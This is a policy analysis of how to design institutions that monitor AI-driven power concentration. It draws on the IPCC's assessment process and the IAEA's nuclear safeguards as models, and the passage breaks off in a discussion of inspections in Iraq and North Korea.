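# Pairing an authoritative synthesizer with independent monitors to track AI power

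## Why one monitor is heeded and several are harder to capture

AI power concentration means that a few actors hold a growing share of economic, political or military power because they control or use artificial intelligence (AI). A monitor gathers evidence on who holds how much power and publishes an assessment, so that others can react while the concentration is still reversible. The assessment has little effect unless governments believe it. But governments and AI companies are the actors it monitors, and they may gain power together. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that then uses it for surveillance.

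Several other fields that faced the same difficulty settled on one recognised body that issues the assessment everyone cites, with independent bodies around it that supply or check the evidence. The best-known examples are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research done by others, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose nuclear inspection findings states compare with their own intelligence. This arrangement combines two properties that a monitor of AI power would need: governments tend to listen to a single body, and several bodies are harder to corrupt.

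### What there is to measure

Power is hard to observe. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Under the paper's definition, concentration becomes extreme when AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Acquisition leaves the most measurable traces, and a monitor that waited for entrenchment would report too late for anyone to act.

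The best figures are for compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI trends, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so ownership figures don't show how much each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world total, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15–20%. Their share could rise quickly. If two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five.

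Published figures on who controls AI compute conflict. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. By Epoch's estimates, those three and Oracle together owned only about 61%, and Meta owned roughly a tenth. The two sources may count different things or use different dates. A minister who reads both has to work out why they differ, unless a recognised body has already done so.

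The market for frontier models, the most capable ones on offer, is much less concentrated. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, two developers offered the models with the best performance for their price three years ago; now eight do, and a model usually keeps its place for only a few months. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, likewise puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, though she argues that a leader could still gain unprecedented power. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible futures for the market, from cheap generic models to a few giants, and regards none as settled.

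How concentrated a market appears depends on where one draws its boundaries. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, warns that the index misleads when the market is defined too broadly, and recommends a separate figure for each layer of the chain. It also cites economists who caution that a high figure may only show that efficient firms won customers.

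Capital is easy to track when it means spending. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) adds a form of capital consolidation that company accounts do not show, in which fewer people, or a single AI agent, decide where a given pool of money goes.

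Government dependence on a few suppliers is even harder to track, because the dependent government is often the main source of information about it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, conceded in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, and said that about 90% of the move to other suppliers was complete. A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic at all, let alone on the industry. They argue that the military has little capacity to oversee its AI because it rents most of it. Outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

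The public knows least about military and surveillance uses of AI. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, became public only because a news outlet sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

None of these parts alone shows who is in charge. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, and production in Switzerland to one. They stress that neither kind of link establishes that a government controls anything. Somebody has to judge whether it does, and others have to accept that judgement.

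### Where clout comes from

Clout is a monitor's ability to make others accept its findings and act on them. A mandate helps because a body that governments have charged with a task gets attention that a research institute has to earn. Membership also helps, because a government that belongs to the body and agreed to its procedures will find it awkward to reject its findings. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose authority is so great that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

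Access and a single quotable finding can help a monitor get heeded even without a mandate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has no member states, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it internal data. This led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding fits in a line: the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Three weeks after publication, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, repeated the figure in reply and broadly agreed with the conclusions.

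*The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes a composite measure of who holds power over AI, argues that a single quotable number can carry influence. It credits the Human Development Index with changing economic debate by combining several dimensions of welfare into one figure that anybody could compare across countries and years. The paper also warns that treating power as a single number is a standard mistake in measuring it, and recommends defining several dimensions first and letting a panel of experts settle the design. That helps, but someone still has to choose the weights, and whoever chooses them can move a company or a country up or down the table. A monitor therefore becomes more worth controlling as its influence grows.

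### How those under observation take control

A monitor is captured when those it monitors, or their allies, control what it looks at, finds or publishes, with or without bribery.

The most obvious way for companies to capture a monitor is to influence who is appointed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned to name an overseer after consulting the industry, and that the audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority receives those reports or can impose a sanction. An overseer chosen this way may still be tough on the companies, but they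 will have had a say in the choice.

Whoever funds a monitor has power over it, even without telling it what to find. The Cambridge project behind Liu and Turobov's report began with money from the MacArthur Foundation and produced the report on a grant from Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. There is no sign that either funder tried to influence the results. But a monitor with only one or two funders can lose its staff if they stop paying, and the damage is the same whether they are hostile or have just lost interest.

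Epoch AI also depends on companies for data, and what they disclose limits what it can know. According to its methodology, it estimates who buys Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. OpenAI has published its total power capacity for three years running, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses all chips in terms of one Nvidia model. For Google DeepMind, whose parent company does not say how it divides its chips, the range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. It is therefore uncertain which of the two has more compute, though Google could settle this by disclosing DeepMind's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data lists a significant minority of the world's AI chips only under "Other".

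Control of wording is subtler, and METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how much it matters. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to publish its top-level conclusions and to say where redactions affected them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A review that METR (2026) published in May was harsher, finding that an earlier company report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR does not look captured on this record, but nobody outside can check its reasoning. When the Commons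 committee asked about the redactions, White declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Legal threats discourage organizations from speaking by making it riskier. The closest recent example involves a supplier rather than a monitor. In February 2026, as Toh and Mullins recount, the US administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could afford to fight this in court, but a research group with twenty staff probably could not, and its directors would know that before they wrote anything.

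### One monitor, or many without a centre

The best case for a single monitor is that it gives everyone the same place to look. Cihon and colleagues argue that central bodies carry more weight with states, spare them duplicate work, and let poorer countries and civil society take part, because following one forum takes fewer resources than following ten. The argument is stronger for AI, since parallel bodies would compete for the same scarce experts. But lobbyists then have only one body to target, and whoever captures it gains the authority that made it useful. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They also warn that a central body could survive while achieving nothing and blocking better attempts.

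Monitors in a network without a centre can start quickly, try different methods and catch one another's errors, and the whole network fails only if all of them fail at once. This protection is weaker if they share a funder or a data source, because one event can then disable several together. Large companies and powerful states can also send people to every forum, which smaller companies and states cannot do.

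The greatest loss from having several monitors is influence. Cihon and colleagues wrote about rule-making bodies, where fragmentation lets a state choose the forum that suits it. With several monitors, people can similarly choose the figure that suits them. A company that wants to look small can cite the OECD's eight competing developers, and its critic can cite Epoch's 71%. Both would be right, and a government that preferred to do nothing could call the evidence mixed.

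### The paired design

A paired, or nested, design tries to keep both the authority of a single monitor and the resistance to capture of several. One recognised body, called the hub or synthesizer, combines the evidence and issues the assessment that others cite. Several independent monitors, called nodes, gather or analyse evidence and do not answer to the hub. The design depends on rules for who supplies evidence, who checks it and who may publish it.

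In the lightest variant, the hub only reviews others' work, as the IPCC does. An AI hub could combine Epoch's estimates of compute with the OECD's market data and METR's findings on the pace of research, and reconcile figures like the 61% and the two-thirds. It would not need the right to enter data centres, so governments would have less reason to resist it. But it could not report what nobody has measured, which might be a lot, as the Pentagon contracts show. Anyone who wanted to distort its findings would try to influence the choice of authors and the wording of the summary.

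In a second variant, the hub takes the measurements and others check them. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, have legal rights of access, and states with satellites and spies can compare the inspectors' findings with their own, so a doctored result risks being openly contradicted. The weakness is that those with the best instruments are mostly powerful states with interests of their own, and a checker without access to AI companies' data can only produce estimates with ranges as wide as the one for DeepMind.

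The hub can also share its measurements and leave the judgement to others. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests gives states its data, and they decide what an event was. There is little to gain from pressuring such a hub over its conclusions, because it draws none. However, this arrangement produces no single verdict, and a government that dislikes what the data suggest can ignore it.

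These labels say little about how an arrangement behaves under pressure. Five questions get closer, and they apply to a monitor of carbon, uranium or prices as much as to one of AI:

1. Who measures? If every node takes its figures from the same company disclosures, there is in effect one source, however many logos appear on the reports.
2. Who issues the verdict? It may be the hub, the nodes, or the governments that receive the evidence, and clout tends to follow the verdict.
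3. Who pays? The answer has to cover the nodes as well as the hub, and include who could stop paying.
4. Who can block? A veto may sit with a member state that must approve the text, or with a company that can redact it or simply keep the door shut.
5. Can a node publish over the hub's head? This freedom, direct publication, decides whether a captured hub can silence the rest. It comes in degrees: METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's consent, but not most of the evidence behind them.

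## The IPCC: governments approve a summary of research they do not run

The IPCC assesses climate research done by others. It runs no weather stations and does not pay its authors. Its members are governments, and it had 195 of them when it approved its latest report on the physical climate. Recent assessment cycles took six to eight years. Each cycle produces three long reports (on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which means cutting emissions) and a synthesis of the three. Few advisory bodies have more influence, and the UN used the IPCC as a partial model for its scientific panel on AI.

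### From outline to approved text

An assessment starts with an outline, which experts draft and governments amend and approve in a plenary session. Delegates fight over the outline because it determines what the report will cover. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said the bargaining over the current cycle's outlines "had some of the quality of an approval session", the stage at which governments go through a finished text line by line. The British climate news site Carbon Brief reported the remark in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

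As EnviroNews Nigeria explains, governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's Bureau can all nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect to lead the work, then makes the selection. For the Sixth Assessment, it picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. After the US government stopped taking part in 2025, a group of American universities with observer status formed an alliance and used their right to nominate US scientists.

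The authors then assess the published research and write successive drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. The Sixth Assessment's physical-science report, published in August 2021, cited more than 14,000 publications. Its 234 authors and review editors dealt with 78,007 comments, about 330 per person. The first draft drew 23,462 of these and the second 51,387, and governments sent the other 3,158 before the approval session. Review editors check that the authors have answered every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers afterwards, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and what the authors replied.

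Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers, which ran to about thirty pages in 2021, line by line. Approval requires consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Chapter authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the main report, which is more than 2,000 pages long, as a whole and leave the chapters to the scientists.

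### Who measures global temperature

The IPCC's best-known number, how much the planet has warmed, comes from groups it doesn't control. In Britain, the Met Office and the University of East Anglia jointly produce a record of global temperatures. In the United States, NASA, the weather and ocean agency NOAA, and the non-profit Berkeley Earth each keep their own. Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, feeds observations into a weather model to reconstruct temperatures everywhere. Each group decides how to correct faulty readings and fill gaps, especially in the Arctic. Their results for 2024 differed slightly.

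| Group | 2024, °C above 1850–1900 | Source of sea temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 1.46 | NOAA's own series |
| NASA | 1.47 | NOAA's series |
| Met Office and East Anglia | 1.53 | Met Office's own series |
| Copernicus | 1.60 | Several, combined in a weather model |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.62 | Met Office's series, adapted |

Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. That goal refers to a long-term average, so one hot year doesn't breach it. Respectable sources disagreed about whether 2024 was above or below 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency and one of the two bodies that set up the IPCC, combined these five records with a Japanese one and estimated the year's warming at 1.55°C, give or take 0.13. Much of the disagreement comes from the nineteenth-century baseline, because few ships took readings then. The groups agree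 far more closely on how much the world has warmed since the 1970s.

For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC's authors averaged four temperature records that reach back to 1850. Three came from the Met Office, NOAA and Berkeley Earth, and the fourth from a German-led team that had used machine learning to fill the gaps in the Met Office's map. NASA's record starts in 1880, too late for the 1850–1900 baseline. By the four-record average, the decade 2011–2020 was 1.09°C warmer than that baseline, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. Governments approved this figure, rounded to 1.1°C, in the opening sentence of the 2023 synthesis. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) quotes that sentence in full.

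These four records are less independent than they look. Oceans cover about 71% of the planet, and three of the four take their sea temperatures from the Met Office. NOAA produces its own sea temperature series, but NOAA and the Met Office both start from the same international archive of ship and buoy readings. On land, NOAA and NASA use the same collection of weather stations, and the other groups' collections heavily overlap with it.

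A fault in the shared readings can therefore affect several records at once, and at least one did. In 2008 David Thompson and colleagues traced an abrupt drop of about 0.3°C in recorded temperatures in 1945 to a change in which countries' ships were reporting. American crews mostly measured water at the engine intake, which warms it, while many British crews hauled it up in buckets, which lets it cool. When the war ended, the British share of readings in the archive jumped, so the ocean appeared to cool suddenly. Extra teams analysing the same archive would not have helped much unless one of them had checked how the crews measured the temperature.

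Having several teams does protect against a dishonest or careless analyst, though. Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the existing records, founded Berkeley Earth partly with money from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who has funded many opponents of climate policy. His team used data from far more stations and developed its own methods. It found the same warming over land as the others had, and Muller said publicly that he had changed his mind. His team could do this analysis because the station data were open.

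### What governments gain and give by approving the text

Line-by-line approval commits governments to the text more than membership alone would. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that observes the sessions, writes that adoption creates "a line of accountability". Diplomats can also use the adopted text against each other without first arguing about whether it is true.

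There is decent evidence that this works. The Fifth Assessment helped shape the Paris temperature goal. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that supports ambitious climate policy, calls the Sixth vital to the outcome of the first global stocktake, which ended in 2023 with a call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Governments carry out this review of collective progress every five years under the Paris Agreement. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff over the next IPCC reports, the institute's head, Bill Hare, recalls that IPCC authors attended the stocktake's workshops and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, is more reserved, noting that science is only one input to a political process. Both can be right, since the IPCC determines what delegates can say about the climate without embarrassment,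 but they still vote according to their interests.

Approval also gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. The best-documented case is the approval of the mitigation summary in Berlin in April 2014. The draft included figures that sorted countries into four groups by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. The 1992 climate convention had divided countries into developed and developing, and only developed countries had to cut emissions. Negotiators were preparing for the Paris conference, and several developing countries feared that income groups in an approved IPCC text would become the basis for new duties. They objected, and the approved summary left out the figures.

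Some authors were angry. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also cut nearly three-quarters of the text on his subject. He suggested renaming the "Summary for Policymakers" the "Summary by Policymakers". Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the mitigation group, defended the process. Its supporters replied that governments had deleted nothing from the underlying report, and that the income-group figures were still available there and in its technical summary.

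That reply is correct and important, because governments had a say over what they endorsed while the scientists kept control of what they published. Victor and other authors set out the dispute in *Science* within months, which probably brought the missing figures more readers than they would otherwise have had. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, by contrast, the evidence stayed secret. But ministers and journalists read the thirty-page summary and seldom the thousand-page report behind it, so deleting a finding from the summary keeps it from most of the readers who give the IPCC its influence.

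A delegation can use its veto to get a sentence cut or softened, but it can't make the authors accept a claim that their chapters contradict. Government pressure is therefore more likely to leave the summary incomplete or too cautious than plainly false.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake came from poor sourcing, not from governments editing the text. Its 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick do not melt that fast. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview with an Indian glaciologist, and neither source was peer-reviewed.

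The IPCC's own checks should have caught it. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not deal with their comments properly. Then, in November 2009, India's environment ministry issued a paper in which the geologist V. K. Raina found no unusual retreat. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair at the time, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Raina understated how much the glaciers were shrinking, but the 2035 date was indefensible, and independent glaciologists, including Graham Cogley, traced it to the magazine. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. Governments had accepted the chapter containing the claim but had not approved the claim itself, because it never appeared in a Summary for Policymakers.

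Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but wanted review editors to make sure that authors answered serious objections. It also wanted clearer rules for unpublished sources and a policy on conflicts of interest. Because the leadership had reacted slowly and badly to the glacier affair, it recommended an executive committee that could act between the panel's sessions. It was timid about line-by-line approval, suggesting that governments send written comments beforehand to save time but proposing no change to their veto.

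Over the next two years the IPCC set up the executive committee, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, and tightened its guidance on sources. It made these improvements only after a public humiliation. Since then reform has become harder. The panel is supposed to review its procedures every five years. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an account of the March 2026 session in Bangkok, officials proposed twelve topics for the overdue review, including author selection and the use of AI. Governments could not agree whether to proceed. Norway thought the lack of consensus might mean the review was over, while Saudi Arabia said it had just begun.

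### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

The Seventh Assessment began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should come out. In earlier cycles they settled this within two years, usually with little argument. They have now failed to agree at six meetings, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa.

Governments disagree over whether all three reports should be out by the end of the second global stocktake, which concludes at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Most European governments and most small island states want them out by then. So does the negotiating group of the least developed countries, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Kenya have led the push for a slower schedule, usually with China's support.

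Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the possible schedules to four, and Bomzan (2026) gives the dates in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. All four have the physical-science report ready in April or May 2028. The fastest two would release the report on the impacts of warming in July 2028 and the one on cutting emissions that September or October. The slowest, which Saudi Arabia and India proposed, would move those two reports to April and July 2029, and the remaining option falls in between. Governments are therefore disagreeing over nine or ten months at most, and only for the reports on impacts and emissions cuts.

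Those who favor a slower schedule say that poorer countries need more time to review drafts and that their scientists need more time to publish research before the cut-off date. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argued that the faster schedule left developing countries too little time for "meaningful input". India told the Addis Ababa session that it was concerned about the place of developing countries' science in the reports. Saudi Arabia objected in Bangkok to compressing the work to meet an outside deadline. Bomzan, who writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to these arguments, adds that the panel discussed aligning its cycles with the stocktake as early as 2017 but never agreed to it.

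This argument has some merit, but it doesn't explain the pattern very well, because many of the smallest and poorest members, which find it hardest to staff a review, want the faster schedule. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quakers, told Carbon Brief that the blocking governments had some genuine concerns about equity, but she suspected that their complaints about capacity and holidays covered for motives they would not state. De Pryck also sees both plain obstruction and legitimate complaints. But the camps don't divide neatly into oil exporters and everyone else. Burundi, Guinea and Tanzania joined India and Russia in Bangkok in opposing Skea's proposal to postpone the whole question.

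Even on the faster schedule, only the physical-science report would be ready for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028. The other two would reach governments during the final political bargaining. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that reports out in 2028 would still put much more pressure on countries to commit to stronger action, but he doubted that they would change anybody's underlying interests.

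Carbon Brief and the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, whose reporters sit in on the closed sessions, report that most governments that spoke in Lima preferred the faster schedule. But the panel decides by consensus, so a minority of members can keep two reports from reaching the meeting where they would matter most. They only have to withhold agreement on a date, without altering a finding or pressuring a scientist.

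### Money as a lever

The IPCC trust fund, which pays for meetings, translation and the travel of scientists from developing countries, depends heavily on voluntary contributions from governments. The United States has provided 30% of all direct contributions since 1988 but gave nothing in the first half of 2025, when the fund took in 1.2 million Swiss francs and the IPCC spent 2.9 million. The fund had started that year with 17.8 million, so it was in no immediate danger, but the WMO was also asking for 300,000 francs for administrative help it used to give free.

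The United States had begun to pull back before that. In February 2025 the administration kept its officials from attending the session in Hangzhou, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported two months later that the US withdrawal had put heavy pressure on the budget. In Bangkok, Inger Andersen, who heads the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, warned that the fund would run out before the end of the cycle if spending kept exceeding contributions. Skea was less worried. He told Carbon Brief that other countries had filled the gap during Trump's first term and that he saw signs of this happening again. Sweden had promised to raise its contribution by 150%.

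The dispute over dates became more serious when it also held up the budget. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that putting off the timeline risked leaving the budget unapproved. Seven months later, Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session on its last evening with neither question settled, which left the IPCC without an agreed budget for the rest of the cycle (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). Scientists working on the reports protested in an open letter, which *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) covered in early November.

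Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts it at about 10 million francs. It cites a French diplomatic source who said that opponents of the 2028 schedule first proposed a partial budget, which would have limited the panel's work, but gave up when they faced a coalition from five continents and China changed its position. If that account is right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule tried to use the budget to get a delay they could not win in the schedule negotiations, and failed because they lost the support of China, the largest country in their group.

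The dates remain undecided until the next session, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that publishing everything before the end of the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. The IPCC announced that its work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work will go on under very difficult conditions. An approved budget only permits the IPCC to spend money, which governments still have to send.

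### If the IPCC stalled

The temperature groups would barely be affected, because they publish new figures every month without asking the IPCC or its members. The WMO combines these figures every year. Since 2023, a team under Piers Forster, a British climate scientist who was a leading author of the Sixth Assessment, has also updated the IPCC's main indicators annually with the IPCC's own methods. Some former IPCC authors have therefore built a small substitute for part of the IPCC's work, and no government approves the results.

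Losing the IPCC would harm other subjects more than temperature tracking. Anybody can average five temperature records, but judging how fast a country could close its coal plants or what a metre of sea-level rise would cost takes hundreds of specialists to weigh studies that disagree. De Pryck notes that governments already bring other material to the stocktake, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between promises and targets, and analyses from the International Energy Agency. Hare worries that without the IPCC, governments would bring "so-called science" too. Both expect governments to choose among sources, and governments will find it easier to dismiss the ones they dislike if they have approved none of them in advance.

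Even the temperature groups share a weakness, their reliance on the United States, which has left the IPCC. NASA and NOAA are American agencies, and the current administration has proposed deep cuts to NOAA's climate work. NOAA also maintains the station collection and helps run the ship archive that groups abroad depend on. Losing NOAA's work would be a common-cause failure, a single event that damages several monitors at once. Scientists elsewhere hold copies of the old readings, so nobody could erase the record of past warming. New readings are more vulnerable because every group needs national weather services to keep taking and sharing them.

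## The IAEA: inspectors checked by national intelligence

The IPCC can work largely from open data because few countries gain anything by hiding temperature data. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium, which a government may badly want to hide, so it sends inspectors. Its accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

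The agency's inspectors and analysts form its Secretariat, under Director General Rafael Grossi. Unlike the test-ban organisation, the Secretariat draws its own conclusions. It reports them to a Board of Governors with 35 member states, which decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board can decide by majority vote, so one government can't hold up a finding as it could at the IPCC. Member states pay compulsory dues, and the United States contributes about a quarter of the total.

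Several governments also monitor each other using their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection, known as national technical means. The IAEA's country reports are confidential until its Board releases them, but governments can publish their own satellite observations without anyone's consent.

### From declaration to conclusion

A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it. It then reports every change in its stock, such as a shipment of fuel or a loss in processing. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency was receiving around 700,000 accounting entries a year.

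Analysts then check the accounts. For each part of a facility, they take the opening stock, add what came in and subtract what went out. If a plant began the year with 1,000 kg of material, received 400 kg and shipped 380 kg, it should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors find only 1,017 kg, the analysts have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 3 kg. At a large plant, the error can be larger than the 8 kg of plutonium that is enough for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg even if none was taken.

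Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They rely on seals and cameras between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a single speck of uranium dust can reveal how far a plant has enriched its uranium, or raised the share of the isotope U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5% U-235, while weapons typically need about 90%. Particles at 60% would therefore cast doubt on a plant's claim to make only reactor fuel. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

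How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

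### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but to test completeness they have to rule out secret work anywhere in the country. Outside information matters most for testing completeness, because inspectors need someone to tell them where to look beyond the declared sites.

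Until 1991 the agency concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries declared. Mayhew argues in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2021) that this was only a habit, since the standard agreement of 1972 already covered "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. The Board confirmed in 1992 that safeguards extended to undeclared material. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country declares more and opens more places to inspectors. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

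The IAEA's statute invites members to share information that might help the agency, including information about other countries. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes such third-party information as a very small part of what the agency uses. Most of its information comes from the inspected country and from its own inspections. The agency also searches scientific papers, trade records and commercial satellite images. By 2014 it was buying these images from about 20 suppliers.

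When a government sends the IAEA a tip, specialists first check whether it makes technical sense. A team that follows the country in question then compares it with everything else on file. If the tip still looks credible, the agency asks the country to explain and may ask to visit the site and take samples. According to the agency's 2014 document, some tips have proved accurate and others have lacked credibility. Staff keep the information on a separate network open only to those who need it, which makes governments more willing to share secrets. The drawback is that a country under suspicion may never see the original evidence or learn who supplied it.

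### Iraq and North Korea: how the agency learned to look for secret sites

Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre throughout the 1980s and found its declared fuel in place, while Iraq worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings there and at other sites across the country. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion. They judged that one plant, which separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets, had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

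National intelligence had done little better. The American list of bombing targets at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991 contained two nuclear sites. The UN Security Council then made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, which allowed inspectors to uncover more than twenty. According to the IAEA, national sources had the little additional information that existed and passed on sanitised versions. Satellite images from member states led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had taken equipment. When inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The British Iraq Inquiry reports that Iraq agreed on 7 July 1991 to give an account of what it called its peaceful nuclear programme.

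Inspectors then dismantled the programme, which they could do because Iraq had just lost a war. By December 1998, according to documents published by the Acronym Institute, no key nuclear disarmament issues remained. The IAEA later argued that broader access and better use of outside information would have exposed the programme earlier. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already on site, but less so for the rest of the programme, because other governments knew little about it.

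A better test came a year later in North Korea, which had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. Some of the plutonium in a sample decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified, and the samples pointed to three dates.

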